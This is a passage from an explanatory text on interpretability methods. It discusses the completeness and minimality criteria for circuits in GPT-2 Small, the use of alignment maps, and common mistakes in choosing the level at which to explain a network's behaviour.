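Removing parts of the model is more complicated than it looks. *Evaluating Explanations* sets out two criteria that Wang and colleagues used in addition to checking that the circuit reproduces the behaviour. Let F(C) be the performance of the circuit C, F(M) that of the whole model M, and K any set of parts inside the circuit. The circuit is *complete* if the difference

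|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every K. It is *minimal* if, for every part v, there is some K for which removing v as well makes a large difference to the circuit.

The network with a built-in backup shows why completeness matters. Its output is a + b, where a copies the input and b takes over if a fails. The circuit containing only a gives the right answers. But when we remove a and set the input to 1, this circuit outputs 0 while the full network outputs 1, so the circuit is incomplete. Adding b makes it complete. The larger circuit is also minimal, because b affects the output once a is removed. In larger models, the criteria can conflict, so we can't always satisfy them all.

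The studies differ in the class of alignment map they use. Wang and colleagues make a claim about the model's own heads, so they don't need to re-describe its activations. Sutter and colleagues used learned maps, and only their linear result is evidence of something the model learned, because the most complex maps fitted just as well before the model was trained.

On present evidence, the circuit claim applies to GPT-2 Small, run at its usual precision on the kinds of sentences researchers have tested. The algorithm claim extends to GPT-2 Medium, and the function claim to both families. The algorithm claim might also extend to both families, because two different circuits can carry out the same steps. To find out, a researcher could apply the same class of linear maps to both families and check whether suppressing the repeated name has the predicted effect in each. The missing tests could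 also narrow the claims. If the circuit varied between random starts, the circuit claim would apply only to the released weights of GPT-2 Small, not to every model with the same architecture and training data.

### Mistakes in assigning a level

The method can fix the level of an explanation before the researcher has considered it. Disabling transistors one at a time could only give an answer about single transistors, which is why the chip seemed to have a Donkey Kong transistor. A sparse autoencoder always returns a list of features, whatever the network does with them, and a search over attention heads will return heads even if the real unit is a direction that many heads share. One safeguard is to repeat the analysis with a method that divides the network differently, then compare the two explanations' predictions for the same intervention.

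A description can also be too abstract to test. "The model uses information about the names" is true of any model that solves the task, so it would hold under every substitution in the table, and the procedure would assign it to the most general level. Such a claim describes only the task, not how the network performs it. The researcher should therefore name, in advance, a successful system that the claim excludes. For example, the three-step algorithm excludes a model that raises the score of the name mentioned once without ever suppressing the repeated one.

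The opposite mistake is to treat a local detail as a general law. *Evaluating Explanations* contrasts the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure with the statement that every member of the Greensbury School Board in 1964 was bald. Even if the second statement is true, it gives no reason to expect a new member to be bald. Every GPT-2 and Pythia model uses attention heads to move names between positions, but that is because they are all transformers. Testing ten more transformers would seem to confirm the pattern, but one recurrent network that solved the task would show that attention heads are not necessary.
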